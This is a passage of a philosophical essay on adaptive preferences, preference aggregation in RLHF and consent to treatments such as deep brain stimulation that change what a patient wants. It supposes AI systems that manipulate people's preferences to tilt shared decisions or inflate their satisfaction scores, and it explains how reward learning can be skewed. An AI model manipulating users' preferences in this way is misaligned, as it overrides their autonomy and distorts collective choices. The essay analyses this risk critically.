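Non-disabled people have got used to their bodies too, so their conviction that they couldn't be happy in a wheelchair may also be an adaptation.

Barnes's objection is much weaker against concern about malnutrition, because the evidence that hunger harms people doesn't depend on how satisfied they are. Undernourished women fall ill more often and lose things they already care about. Anyone who wants to discount what a disabled person says about her own life needs comparable evidence, and her satisfaction with fewer options isn't such evidence.

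### Whether a desire's origin matters

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, rejects one way of discrediting adaptive preferences, which is to hold that satisfying them does a person less good because of how she came to have them. He imagines watching late-night infomercials until he wants nothing more than a Flowbee, a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner. If he has lost interest by the time it arrives, getting it does him no good. But if he is glad to get it and stays glad, he is better off, even though aggressive marketing gave him the desire.

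Satisfying a desire can still be bad for someone because of its consequences. If the gadget cost more than Heathwood could afford, he might have had more satisfaction over his life if he had never bought it. Similarly, he thinks calling a desire "inauthentic" can only mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires, and that conflict would count against satisfying it wherever the desire came from.

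Heathwood considers someone who will never afford fancy dinners or the symphony, though he does not discuss adaptive preferences by name. This person will probably be better off keeping a taste for mashed potatoes and Muzak than acquiring tastes she can't satisfy.

This approach gives no reason to discount what Jayamma wants and gets, but it doesn't excuse the kiln for underpaying her either. A fair wage would presumably help her fulfill desires she already has, such as feeding her children well, so she would be better off with it whether or not she resents not getting it. Heathwood also stresses that a theory of welfare concerns only how well a life goes for the person living it, not what anyone ought to do or how the life ranks in dignity or achievement.

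Elster and Heathwood can therefore both be right. If the fox really has stopped wanting grapes, giving him a bunch doesn't benefit him, no matter why he stopped. But a desire's origin matters when someone uses the desire to justify whatever produced it, so it doesn't follow that the council was right to shut the gate, or that the fox's indifference is evidence that it was.

People's contentment with an arrangement does least to justify it when those who benefit from the arrangement also produced the contentment. In a passage that Nussbaum quotes, John Stuart Mill argued that men wanted women to obey willingly and used the whole force of education to bring this about. A husband who defends the arrangement by pointing to his wife's contentment is citing something that men set out to produce. An AI rewarded for satisfying people would be in a similar position if it had first taught them to expect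 little.

Sen goes further than Elster or Heathwood. He holds that being unable to get the nourishment one needs matters in itself, not only because it leaves a person dissatisfied. On that view, something would be wrong even if a whole population had adapted to hunger so fully that no one was dissatisfied.

### Leaving people alone or stirring them up

Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in the desert outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before the government ran a consciousness-raising program there, the women had known no other way of living and had apparently felt no anger about their conditions. By the time Nussbaum met them, they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, protecting their food from flies, and washing more often. When she asked what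 the biggest change had been, they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

The program made the women more discontented while they still lacked much of what they had learned to demand. An optimizer that counted only frustrated wants could have scored this as a harm and chosen to leave the village alone. It would also have sent its help elsewhere, because people who want nothing more have no unmet wants. Deferring to the women's preferences would have preserved the conditions that led them to want so little.

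But the program itself changed the women's preferences, and they hadn't asked for that. Nussbaum acknowledges that feminists who challenge contented women are accused of brainwashing people who already had ideas of their own. Consent doesn't easily answer that accusation, because while the women could agree to attend a meeting, they could hardly agree in advance to acquire grievances they couldn't yet imagine.

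Nussbaum describes how the women in the program came to see that their situation was bad, and then that they had a right to a better one. Teaching them that flies and dirty water cause disease is easier to defend, because it gave them facts relevant to what they presumably already wanted, such as healthy children. Coming to think of themselves as people with rights, however, gave them a new standard for judging their lives.

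Nussbaum doesn't claim that this new standard is neutral. She quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos for the Self-Employed Women's Association, as saying that poor women who watched other poor women serving as health workers gained the confidence to try it themselves. But videos can also teach women to hide in the house or to accept abuse, and Nussbaum doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish good videos from bad ones. She thinks we approve of Datania's videos because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good for people.

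Nussbaum reports that the women wouldn't choose to go back to living as they did before the program. Their later approval carries some weight, like the grown piano student's thanks to her parents. It would carry more if they hadn't given their answers as a group to a visiting scholar.

A government can avoid some of the dilemma by improving people's circumstances before trying to change what they want. Nussbaum proposes that policy should secure capabilities, meaning real opportunities, and leave people free not to use them. A village pump gives every woman access to clean water without requiring her to be angry about the old well, and anyone who prefers the well can keep using it. The pump will probably change what she wants, as the tram did, but she can compare it with the well before she decides. This approach is less effective at the brick kiln, where the owner has little reason to raise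 women's wages until they demand it, so the women may have to become discontented before their circumstances improve.

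## How much the indifferent and the adaptable count in a shared decision

Many decisions have to be the same for everyone, unlike a new pump, which some villagers can use while others keep using the old well. A company whose chatbot serves millions of people has to choose a default answer to a question about religion, and the empty building in Ada, Ben and Cleo's village can become a sports hall or a library, not both. As before, Ada gives the hall 9 and the library 0, Cleo gives them 0 and 8, and Ben gives both 5, so the hall wins by 14 to 13. Any rule for combining these scores has to settle how much Ben's fives should count, and whether they should count more once someone has taught him to care.

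### Ben's two fives

Social choice theory, the study of rules for combining preferences, has an axiom for people like Ben. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) imagine a planner who ranks options by how well off each person would be under each one. They require that the ranking not depend on the well-being level of anyone who is "unconcerned", meaning indifferent among all the options. If we also assume that the ranking of two options depends only on people's well-being under those two, the axiom covers anyone who is indifferent between them, whatever she thinks of the others.

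Adding up scores satisfies the axiom, because Ben adds the same amount to both totals. If he were more cheerful and gave both buildings 100, the hall would still win by one point, 109 to 108. Some reasonable-looking rules violate the axiom, such as picking the building with the higher median score. With Ben at 5 for both, both medians are 5 and the buildings tie. With Ben at 10 for both, the medians are 9 for the hall and 8 for the library, so the hall wins only because Ben, who doesn't care which they build, scored both higher.

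The axiom removes Ben's influence only while he is indifferent. If he comes to prefer the library, even slightly, the axiom no longer applies, and his influence then depends on how the village compares his preference with Ada's.

### Comparing one person's points with another's

The hall's one-point win depends on treating the villagers' points as comparable. D'Aspremont and Gevers work out which comparisons different rules require. Summing compares people's gains and losses but not how well off they are. If we add 100 to both of Cleo's scores, the hall still wins by a point. Under maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person does best, the planner must know who is worst off but doesn't need to know how much anyone gains.

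A planner can't stay neutral by refusing both comparisons. On d'Aspremont and Gevers's reading of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, the only rule left would be a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always win. The theorem assumes that the planner respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options without regard to the others.

Relative utilitarianism relaxes the second assumption. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived this rule from a weakened version of Arrow's axioms. The planner stretches or shrinks each person's scale to run from 0 to 1, then adds up the results. Ada's 9 and Cleo's 8 both become 1, so the hall and the library tie. Ben's scale has no range to stretch, so he favors neither.

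Suppose Ben reads a pleasant article about libraries and now scores the hall 5 and the library 5.01. The raw sums still favor the hall, by 14 to 13.01. But on the new scale Ben's scores become 0 and 1, and the library wins by 2 to 1. With only two options, the method amounts to a majority vote, in which the faintest preference counts as much as the strongest. To get the library chosen, an AI would have to shift Ben's scores by more than a point under the raw sum, but by almost nothing under this rule.

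The natural defense, from which Dhillon and Mertens start, is that two options are too few to show how much anyone cares, so evidence about the strength of a preference has to come from comparisons with further alternatives. Suppose the village adds a third option, a waste depot. Ada and Ben score it at 0, and Cleo, who lives next door, scores it at −8. Ben's preference for the library over the hall now shrinks to 0.002, because the depot widens the range of his scale. But Cleo's scale now runs from −8 to 8, which puts the hall halfway up, and the hall wins by about 2.5 to 2.

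Adding the depot, which nobody would choose, has therefore reversed the result. Dhillon and Mertens accept this, since they drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that keeps strength of preference from counting. The drawback is that Cleo's wish for the library now counts for half as much only because she dreads the depot. Whoever writes the list of options can change people's weights by choosing what to include, although a fixed list covering a wide range of outcomes would make this harder.

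### Recruiting Ben

Suppose Ben agrees to let the AI change his preferences. He is happy with either building, so he doesn't mind which one he comes to prefer.

| | Hall | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ben as he is | 14 | 13 |
| Ben taught to value the library at 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Ben taught to value the hall at 10 | 19 | 13 |

Whoever chooses which new preference to offer people also chooses the outcome. If the AI offers Ben a love of libraries, Ada loses a decision she would have won, although she agreed to nothing and nobody persuaded her. Suppose a larger town has 60 people with Ada's scores, 40 with Cleo's and 900 with Ben's. The hall leads by 220 points, and the AI can reverse that by teaching only 45 of the 900 to love the library.

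An optimizer that used the later standard would recruit Ben for the hall, because 19 is more than 18. That choice reflects Ada caring one point more than Cleo, but it also depends on both tastes being equally easy to teach. If Ben could learn to value the library at 10 but the hall at no more than 6, the highest totals would be 18 for the library and 15 for the hall. The library would then win because a love of libraries is easier to teach, a fact unrelated to what anyone in the village wanted.

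Political campaigns also try to win over people who don't care. But rival campaigns can approach the same voters, and none of them counts the votes, whereas the AI would both persuade people and count their preferences.

Ben's consent is a good answer to the complaint that the AI wronged him, but it doesn't answer Ada's complaint. Most democracies forbid people to sell their votes, even though the buyer and seller agree, because the sale harms other people. If Ben's new preference counts in the shared decision, agreeing to acquire it is like selling his vote, even if nobody pays him.

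The earlier standard would protect Ada because it would keep Ben's scores at 5 and 5 whatever the AI taught him. But to apply it, the village has to distinguish a taste the AI installed in Ben from one he discovered, and the AI could make that harder by choosing which plans to show him.

Maximin, which scores each option by its value to the worst-off person, can reward changing people just as a sum can. If the AI changes nobody, both buildings score 0, because Cleo gets nothing from the hall and Ada gets nothing from the library. If the AI makes Cleo value the hall at 10, the hall's score rises to 5, which is its value to Ben. Maximin also directs the AI first to the most dissatisfied people, which means Ben once Cleo is content.

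Maximin can also make a single person decisive. Suppose a fourth villager, Dan, lives opposite the site and scores both buildings at −1 because of the noise. If the AI gets him to mind the library slightly less, raising its score to −0.9, the library wins however strongly everyone else prefers the hall. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that under leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person, the worst-off person's strict preference likewise prevails even if everyone better off disagrees.

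### Expensive and cheap tastes

A person can also change her own preferences in ways that affect what others get. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a society that distributes money so that everyone is equally satisfied. A man called Louis deliberately cultivates expensive tastes. He becomes less satisfied on the same income, so the society has to give him more, at everyone else's expense. Dworkin thought Louis had no claim to the extra money.

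Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo share 300 dollars a month, and each of them needs 20 dollars for a point of satisfaction. An AI divides the money so that they are equally satisfied. If Cleo's tastes change so that she needs a different amount for each point, everyone's share changes.

| Cleo's tastes | Cost of a point for Cleo | Cleo's share | Share for Ada and for Ben | Satisfaction of each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
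| Ordinary | 20 dollars | 100 dollars | 100 dollars | 5 |
| Expensive | 40 dollars | 150 dollars | 75 dollars | 3.75 |
| Cheap | 10 dollars | 60 dollars | 120 dollars | 6 |

The last row raises the reverse question of whether someone who accepts cheap tastes should get less. Everyone, including Cleo, is more satisfied, so no one has an obvious complaint. But Ada, who refused to change, now has twice as much to spend as Cleo, who agreed. An AI that equalized satisfaction would have a reason to look for more volunteers like Cleo, and each would end up with a smaller share.

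Maximizing total satisfaction has the opposite effect. If each additional point of satisfaction costs a person the same amount, the AI gives Cleo all 300 dollars once her tastes are cheap, and nothing if they are expensive. Either way, people's shares depend on how efficiently they turn money into satisfaction, so an AI that could change that efficiency could move money between people without breaking its rule.

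Dworkin preferred to give people equal resources and let them live with their tastes. He described Jude, who has less money than everyone else because he wants so little. Jude reads Hemingway and develops a wish to see bullfights in Spain, which he can't afford. Dworkin thought it would be unfair to refuse Jude the money when he would still have no more than others. On this view, a person with cheap tastes keeps his claim to an equal share. Jude could still come to want more, but if the AI made Cleo's contentment permanent, she would never ask for the rest of her share, so someone would have to keep it for her.

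Equal resources also help less with the building, because the villagers can't each buy a third of it. They could divide its use, with sports on some days and books on others, but a choice that has to be the same for everyone still needs a rule for combining preferences.

### Learning a score from pooled answers

Companies that train chatbots already use such a rule, though it isn't obvious from the training method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The company pools their choices and uses them to fit a reward function, which gives each response a numerical score. It then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

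The usual fitting procedure assumes that the probability of a rater choosing response A over response B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The formula treats disagreement as random noise around scores that everyone shares. If 75 percent of raters choose A, the procedure sets d at about 1.1, whether those raters care a lot or hardly at all.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, this procedure ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. The Borda count depends on how often people prefer an option, not on how much they prefer it. If the village used this method for its two buildings, Ada would choose the hall, Cleo the library, and Ben either one at random. The result would be a tie, even if Ada valued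 the hall at 900.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss with a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80 percent of users lose one point from reading about the grant and the other 20 percent gain 50, the average user gains 9.2 points. But users prefer the answer without the information in four out of five comparisons, so that answer gets the higher learned score.

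Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the learned ranking matches average utility if individual differences act like the same random noise on every option. They note that ignoring how strongly people feel offers some protection, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their model counts an indifferent rater as half a vote for each side. In the town of 1,000, 60 people choose the hall, 40 choose the library, and the 900 who are like Ben answer at random. On average the hall gets 51 percent of the votes, compared with 60 percent if only the people who care had answered. It still comes first, as the indifference axiom requires, but the learned gap falls to a tenth of what it would be without the 900. Suppose the original chatbot recommends each building half the time, and the company trains it with a setting that multiplies the gap by ten.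 It would recommend the hall 98 percent of the time if only the people who care had answered, and about 60 percent of the time with everyone included. If each person answers just once, the random answers would put the library ahead about one time in four.

The 900 are also very easy to win over. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, a person who prefers the library by 0.01 chooses it every time, so a tiny shift in their preferences could turn the hall's 510 to 490 lead into a 940 to 60 defeat. Real raters who barely care would probably still answer almost at random, so the effect would be weaker.

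Pooling also hides how many people are indifferent. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of recent work, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that with one comparison per rater, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Whichever option is chosen, half the people in the divided population will mind, while nobody in the indifferent one will. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these populations apart. For example, if we ask everyone the same question twice, Ada and Cleo will repeat their answers and Ben often won't.

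Cleo can exploit the method by lying. Suppose the village asks about all three options, including the depot, and Ben's scores for the two buildings are again 5 and 5. Cleo prefers the hall to the depot, but she could claim to prefer the depot.

| Borda count | Cleo answers honestly | Cleo claims to prefer the depot to the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Library | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Depot | 0.08 | 0.25 |

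Her lie gets her the library, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that raters who disagree have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Often nobody has to lie to change the result, because the company chooses which responses to compare. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of a response can change the learned scores, and a language model can easily produce many paraphrases of one answer.

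### How much the average user loses

Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the average utility that a training method achieves with the best average possible. It assumes that raters choose somewhat noisily, so their choices carry some information about the strength of their preferences, and finds that RLHF can still fall far short of the best average in the worst case. The more consistently raters choose whatever they slightly prefer, the less their choices show how much they care, and the larger the possible loss. An alternative called Nash learning, which is designed to find the chatbot that does best in head-to-head comparisons with any rival, has the best possible guarantee for a method that sees one comparison per rater, but that guarantee also gets worse as choices become more consistent.

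Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a more favorable view of RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. In their analysis, RLHF can come close to the best average usefulness if the responses shown to raters resemble those the model already produces. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is reassuring about the average user, but Ada could still lose everything in a decision that was nearly optimal on average.

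A more direct remedy is to ask people how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only comparisons can reliably find the model people would most prefer, because comparisons don't show whether fixing a factual error in one answer matters more than improving the style of another. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses. Models trained with these judgments did better on standard tests than models trained on comparisons alone.

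However, willingness to pay brings back the problem of comparing how strongly different people want things. A student who needs a Pell Grant may value the information far more than a richer classmate values a shorter answer, and still be able to pay less for it. The method probably works better for weighing one person's preferences against each other than against someone else's.

### Training on people who disagree

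In 2024 several groups of researchers proposed ways to keep minority preferences from being lost when preferences are averaged. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF estimates separate reward functions for groups of people with similar preferences, then trains the model to do as well as it can for the group it serves worst. Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of pluralistic alignment, in which a model offers several reasonable answers, adopts a particular perspective on request, or gives different answers in the same proportions as a population does. PRISM, a dataset from the same year, recorded the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries.

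*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cautions that a method can take account of diversity and still train the model toward a single answer. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, changes which answer wins but doesn't necessarily preserve the others. Like maximin in the village, it would also reward a system for changing the worst-served group's preferences if it collected new ratings from people the system had already influenced.

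*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a trained model is affected by how disagreement is handled. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. People who rated the same response disagreed in about 85 percent of cases. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

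The researchers then trained seven models on different versions of the ratings. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than using the majority's verdict. A five-point scale reduced it about 22 percent more than a yes-or-no scale, which left out neutral answers. Simpler formats thus seem to lose useful information about how strongly people feel, and perhaps about their indifference.

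The 53 percent figure needs some caution. Each response had about three raters, so keeping every rating may also have given the models about three times as many examples to learn from. Ali and colleagues also measured success by how far toxicity fell, not by how well the models served people who disagreed with the majority, such as raters who found most of the responses harmless and so gained nothing from the larger reduction.

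Their data also suggest a limit to methods that treat a demographic group as one person. Agreement about toxicity within each group was low, ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so a model that served women or conservatives well on average could still serve many of them badly.

Current models seem to reflect some people much better than others. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied far less than the people's. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward functions with survey answers from different groups and finds that they consistently favor some groups' opinions over others'. How closely they matched people's opinions varied more between reward functions than between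 groups. But the groups ranked in a similar order across reward functions, so a company can't count on escaping the bias by switching to another one.

### Norms that people negotiate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than a combination of people's preferences. "All relevant stakeholders" would negotiate and agree on these standards. The paper argues, among other objections, that combining preferences gives people an incentive to misreport them, and that stated preferences may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable.

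In the village, Ada and Cleo could negotiate about how the AI may behave before anyone decides about the building. Ada would want to stop it from recruiting Ben for the library, and Cleo would want to stop it from recruiting him for the hall, so they could easily agree that it may not try to change what anyone wants from the building. That norm protects Ben even if he takes no part in the negotiation, because it serves Ada's and Cleo's own interests.

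But Ben is protected only while Ada and Cleo disagree. If both wanted the hall, neither would object to teaching Ben to love it. They might also agree to put the parking lot beside his house, which he does care about. He skipped the meeting because he didn't care about the building, and nobody told him it would also decide on parking. His absence is therefore weak evidence that he consents to whatever the others agree on.

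People also stay away for reasons other than indifference. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participatory methods put the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values, so the results may depend on the meetings and institutions each community has, and existing inequalities may grow. Li cites a study in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI and chose some that differed from developers' rules. If such people don't take part, the norms are likely to be different as well as less popular.

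Pooled ratings have the same weakness, since a student who never uses the college chatbot has no influence on its reward function. But a reward function doesn't have the authority of an agreement. If the standard is what all stakeholders accept, someone has to speak for Ben, or for a child or a person not yet born. A representative could ask which norms Ben would have reason to accept, or try to work out what he would want if he knew more, but either way the village is again estimating his preferences.

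*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later proposal involving some of the same researchers, observes that a preference ranking looks the same whether it comes from conviction, addiction or social pressure. It proposes that AI systems represent people's reasons as well as their rankings, so that a system could tell a change of mind that someone would endorse on reflection from one produced by manipulation. The paper acknowledges that this work is still mostly theoretical. A system that represented reasons might discount a love of libraries that the AI had installed in Ben, unless the AI had also given him reasons he would endorse on reflection.

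Negotiation also puts people like Cleo, who can attend and are willing to change, at a disadvantage. If everyone knows that the AI could make her love the hall, the easiest settlement is for her to accept the modification and let Ada have her way. Ada has the stronger bargaining position because she refuses to change and Cleo does not. Cleo may therefore do better to hide her willingness to change, or to insist that the negotiators rule out modification before they discuss the building.

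## Consent to treatment that changes what a patient wants

Cleo's willingness to be changed weakens her position because Ada can exploit it. A patient who agrees to a treatment that may alter her preferences usually has no such rival, so the effect of her agreement alone is easier to see. Doctors often need this kind of agreement because drugs, brain surgery and electrical brain stimulation can all change a patient's mood, tolerance of risk and choices about later treatment.

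### A choice between mobility and judgment

In deep brain stimulation, a device in the chest sends current to electrodes that surgeons have placed deep in the brain. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man in the Netherlands who had the operation for advanced Parkinson's. Three years later he entered hospital in a manic state that the stimulation had caused. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and had run up serious debts. A mood stabilizer didn't help.

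His doctors could restore his insight and judgment by adjusting the stimulation, but his Parkinson's symptoms then became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting avoided both problems, so he could live either in a nursing home, bedridden but lucid, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. When the stimulation was off, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the stimulation and the ward. He was legally committed in accordance with his wishes.

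Leentjens later returned to the case with two ethicists. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) explains that the disease had gradually narrowed the range of stimulation that let him move well without losing his inhibitions. A systematic review, *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, lists mania among the more common psychiatric disorders that follow stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, where this man had his electrodes. But Pugh (2019) points out in *No going back?* that few patients ever have to choose between their mobility and their competence.

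### Why the doctors asked him with the stimulator off

The doctors deferred to the unstimulated man because he could reason about the decision. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) uses English law's test for this ability as its example. To have capacity, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may have the capacity to choose between two painkillers but not between two operations.

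This test does not inherently favor the unstimulated state. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, whose epilepsy responds well to stimulation. When the device is off, her seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so her doctors should ask her while it is on. If a patient seems to lack capacity, Meier and D'Sa recommend switching the device to its other state and trying again.

The Dutch patient made his choice while he was bedridden, and immobility was one of the two things he had to compare. It would have been permanent in the nursing home. Being bedridden might have led him to give too much weight to escaping that condition, just as severe pain can distort a decision. But asking him while he could move would have hidden from him how bad immobility was, and asking him while he was lucid may similarly have made it harder to remember how mania felt.

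A more serious objection is that the manic man would have to live with a decision he had no authority over. Leentjens and colleagues think stimulation can change a person's narrative identity, meaning his values, social roles and understanding of his own life, as a divorce or the death of a spouse can. They deny that it literally replaces one person with another. They care most about whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. On this view, the manic man's opinion has some weight even if he can't give valid consent.

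His opinion might have matched the choice. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more authentic when stimulated and regarded his unstimulated life as alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that this is speculation because it rests on her interpretation, not on anything he reported. A simpler explanation is that he hated being unable to move and was willing to give up his judgment for mobility. If so, the stimulation satisfied a preference he already had, and the earlier standard supports it without relying on the preferences he had afterwards.

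### When both versions of a patient can decide

If a patient has capacity in only one state, the test of capacity settles which state to ask her in. It doesn't settle this for Ruth, Meier and D'Sa's second imaginary patient, who has capacity in both. Ruth has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and has just learned that she has bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her a simple operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer, or a harder one that would try to remove it. When the device is on, her mood is low and she finds the harder operation too risky, but when it is off, she is more confident and feels able to manage the operation.

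Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed:

| Method | Result for Ruth if her device is usually on and the surgeons see her that way first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice she makes in her usual state | Simple operation | Her usual state may change later |
| Follow her latest choice | Harder operation | The order of the appointments decides |
| Follow her earliest choice | Simple operation | She has had the least time to think |
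| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state | Unknown | She must read them in one state or the other |
| Change the treatments on offer until she makes the same choice in both states | A new plan, if one exists | She may have few real options left |

If the surgeons had first seen Ruth with the device off, her earliest and latest choices would have been reversed. The order of two appointments is a poor reason to operate or not. Showing Ruth her recorded reasons is more promising, and Meier and D'Sa expect it to show what she wants in the most detail. But if her choice still differs between the two states after she has read them in both, she has no neutral state in which to settle the matter.

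The law avoids the problem by following the latest choice of a patient with capacity. It also lets Ruth refuse to have the device switched off at all. This rule is practical and protects patients from doctors who think they know which preferences are truly the patient's own, but it doesn't show that Ruth's latest choice is the better guide to what is good for her.

*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) bases authenticity on a person's values over time rather than at one moment. On this account, if Ruth has taken risks for a longer life before, that history supports the harder operation. The account is less helpful when illness has shaped those values. In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, a hypothetical patient welcomes her new desires while the device is on but is horrified by them once the effects wear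 off. If such a patient has been anorexic since she was thirteen, the values she has held longest may include the wish to be thin.

### Information and freedom from pressure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent usually requires capacity, adequate information and a voluntary decision. Treatments that change the patient complicate the last two conditions as well as the first.

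The problem with information comes from what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience. A person learns something from it that she could not have learned otherwise, and it also changes her core preferences or her sense of what it is like to be herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. Someone who has never been in love can't learn what it is like from a friend's description, however detailed, and she can't simply imagine having preferences she doesn't yet have. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) concludes that choices of this kind limit our ability to make informed and rational plans.

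This argument is weaker against a patient who relies on other people's reports than against one who tries to imagine how the treatment will feel. Someone who has spoken to enough parents can predict that having a child would probably reverse her preference for a childless life, even if she can't imagine wanting a child. Similarly, doctors can tell a patient how often people become manic after the treatment and what they tend to do. She would then know roughly how her life would go and how she would probably feel about it, but not what it would be like.

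Paul suggests that people can choose partly for the sake of discovery. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul says there is revelation even in choices that bring hardship. That may be a good reason to emigrate, but few people would risk psychosis to find out what it is like.

Reversible treatment is another way to avoid the problem. Pugh observes that the Dutch patient had experienced both severe immobility and mania before he made his choice, so he understood his options better than most patients do. Pugh also distinguishes a change that ends on its own, as a cold does, from one that a person can end when she wants. A patient with a stimulator can try the changed state, turn the stimulator off, and then decide whether to turn it back on.

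Even so, no one should promise that switching the device off will fully return a patient to her earlier state. Inserting the electrodes can scar the brain, and Pugh describes evidence that some benefits may persist without stimulation in patients who have had it for more than four and a half years. Ruth would also remember her first conversation with the surgeons when they switched off her device for the second, and the trial period would have become part of what she knew and cared about.

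Whether consent is voluntary depends on who or what is influencing the patient. Leentjens and colleagues warn that the wish to take part in research should be the patient's own, not the result of pressure from a partner or family. They also point out that a patient can stop taking pills whenever she likes, whereas someone with a stimulator depends largely on a doctor to adjust it. If stimulation is rewarding, the treatment itself may produce the wish to continue. The anorexia paper cautions that a patient can keep stimulating a reward area of her brain without valuing the result, so her repeated requests for more are weak evidence that she would endorse the treatment on reflection.

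On the usual view, people have authority over their own bodies and minds even when they use it badly, so even a very good forecast of what they will want can't replace their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. If consent only protected people's welfare, it would be hard to say why such a refusal should count. Because people also have this authority, a refusal can be decisive even when the person lacks the information or capacity to give valid consent. Ada therefore doesn't have to justify her refusal to be changed, while Cleo's agreement has to meet all three conditions for valid consent. Ben has said only that he doesn't mind which building the village gets, which doesn't authorize anyone to change him.

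### Personality and belief after psychedelics

A patient can have a stimulator switched off but can't undo the experience of taking psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms. In 2011, Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported on 52 volunteers who took a high dose. More than a year later, those who had a mystical experience were still more open to new ideas and experiences than before. The volunteers were healthy and had chosen to join a psychedelic study, so they may have been unusually ready for such a change.

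Later research suggests that psilocybin is less exceptional in changing personality than it first appeared. Brandon Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared psilocybin therapy with escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, in 59 people with depression. Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, fell in both groups, and personality changes did not differ significantly between the treatments. With about thirty people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if the result holds up, patients who agree to take a common antidepressant are also agreeing to some change in personality.

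Evidence on beliefs is similarly mixed. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who planned to take psilocybin on their own. Afterwards, respondents tended to attribute more of a mind to other living and nonliving things, but they did not become more likely to call themselves believers rather than atheists. The study had no control group, and most participants dropped out before the last questionnaire, which 657 people completed.

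William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued in 2021 that psilocybin calls for enhanced consent, in which clinicians discuss possible changes in personality and values along with the medical risks. This seems right, since a patient who would hate to become more mystical can then decline. But if Paul is right, even after this discussion she still won't know what the experience would be like.

### Judging by the person who results

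The patient can't know everything beforehand, so one could rely on what she would say afterwards, as Sunstein's test for nudges does. Paul and Sunstein found that test indecisive for life-changing choices. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) examines what happens when a government uses it anyway.

He imagines that he has no children and prefers it that way, because he values his friendships, his volunteering and the money he can give to causes. The government nudges him into adopting a child. He bonds with the child, comes to prefer being a parent, and is glad he was nudged. The nudge therefore passes the test, although the government steered him toward something he didn't want and relied on the adoption to change his mind.

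An obvious fix is to require that he approve both before and after. This would block the nudge, but Pettigrew argues that it doesn't solve the general problem, partly because it gives each self a veto, so a slight reluctance today could outweigh decades of happiness.

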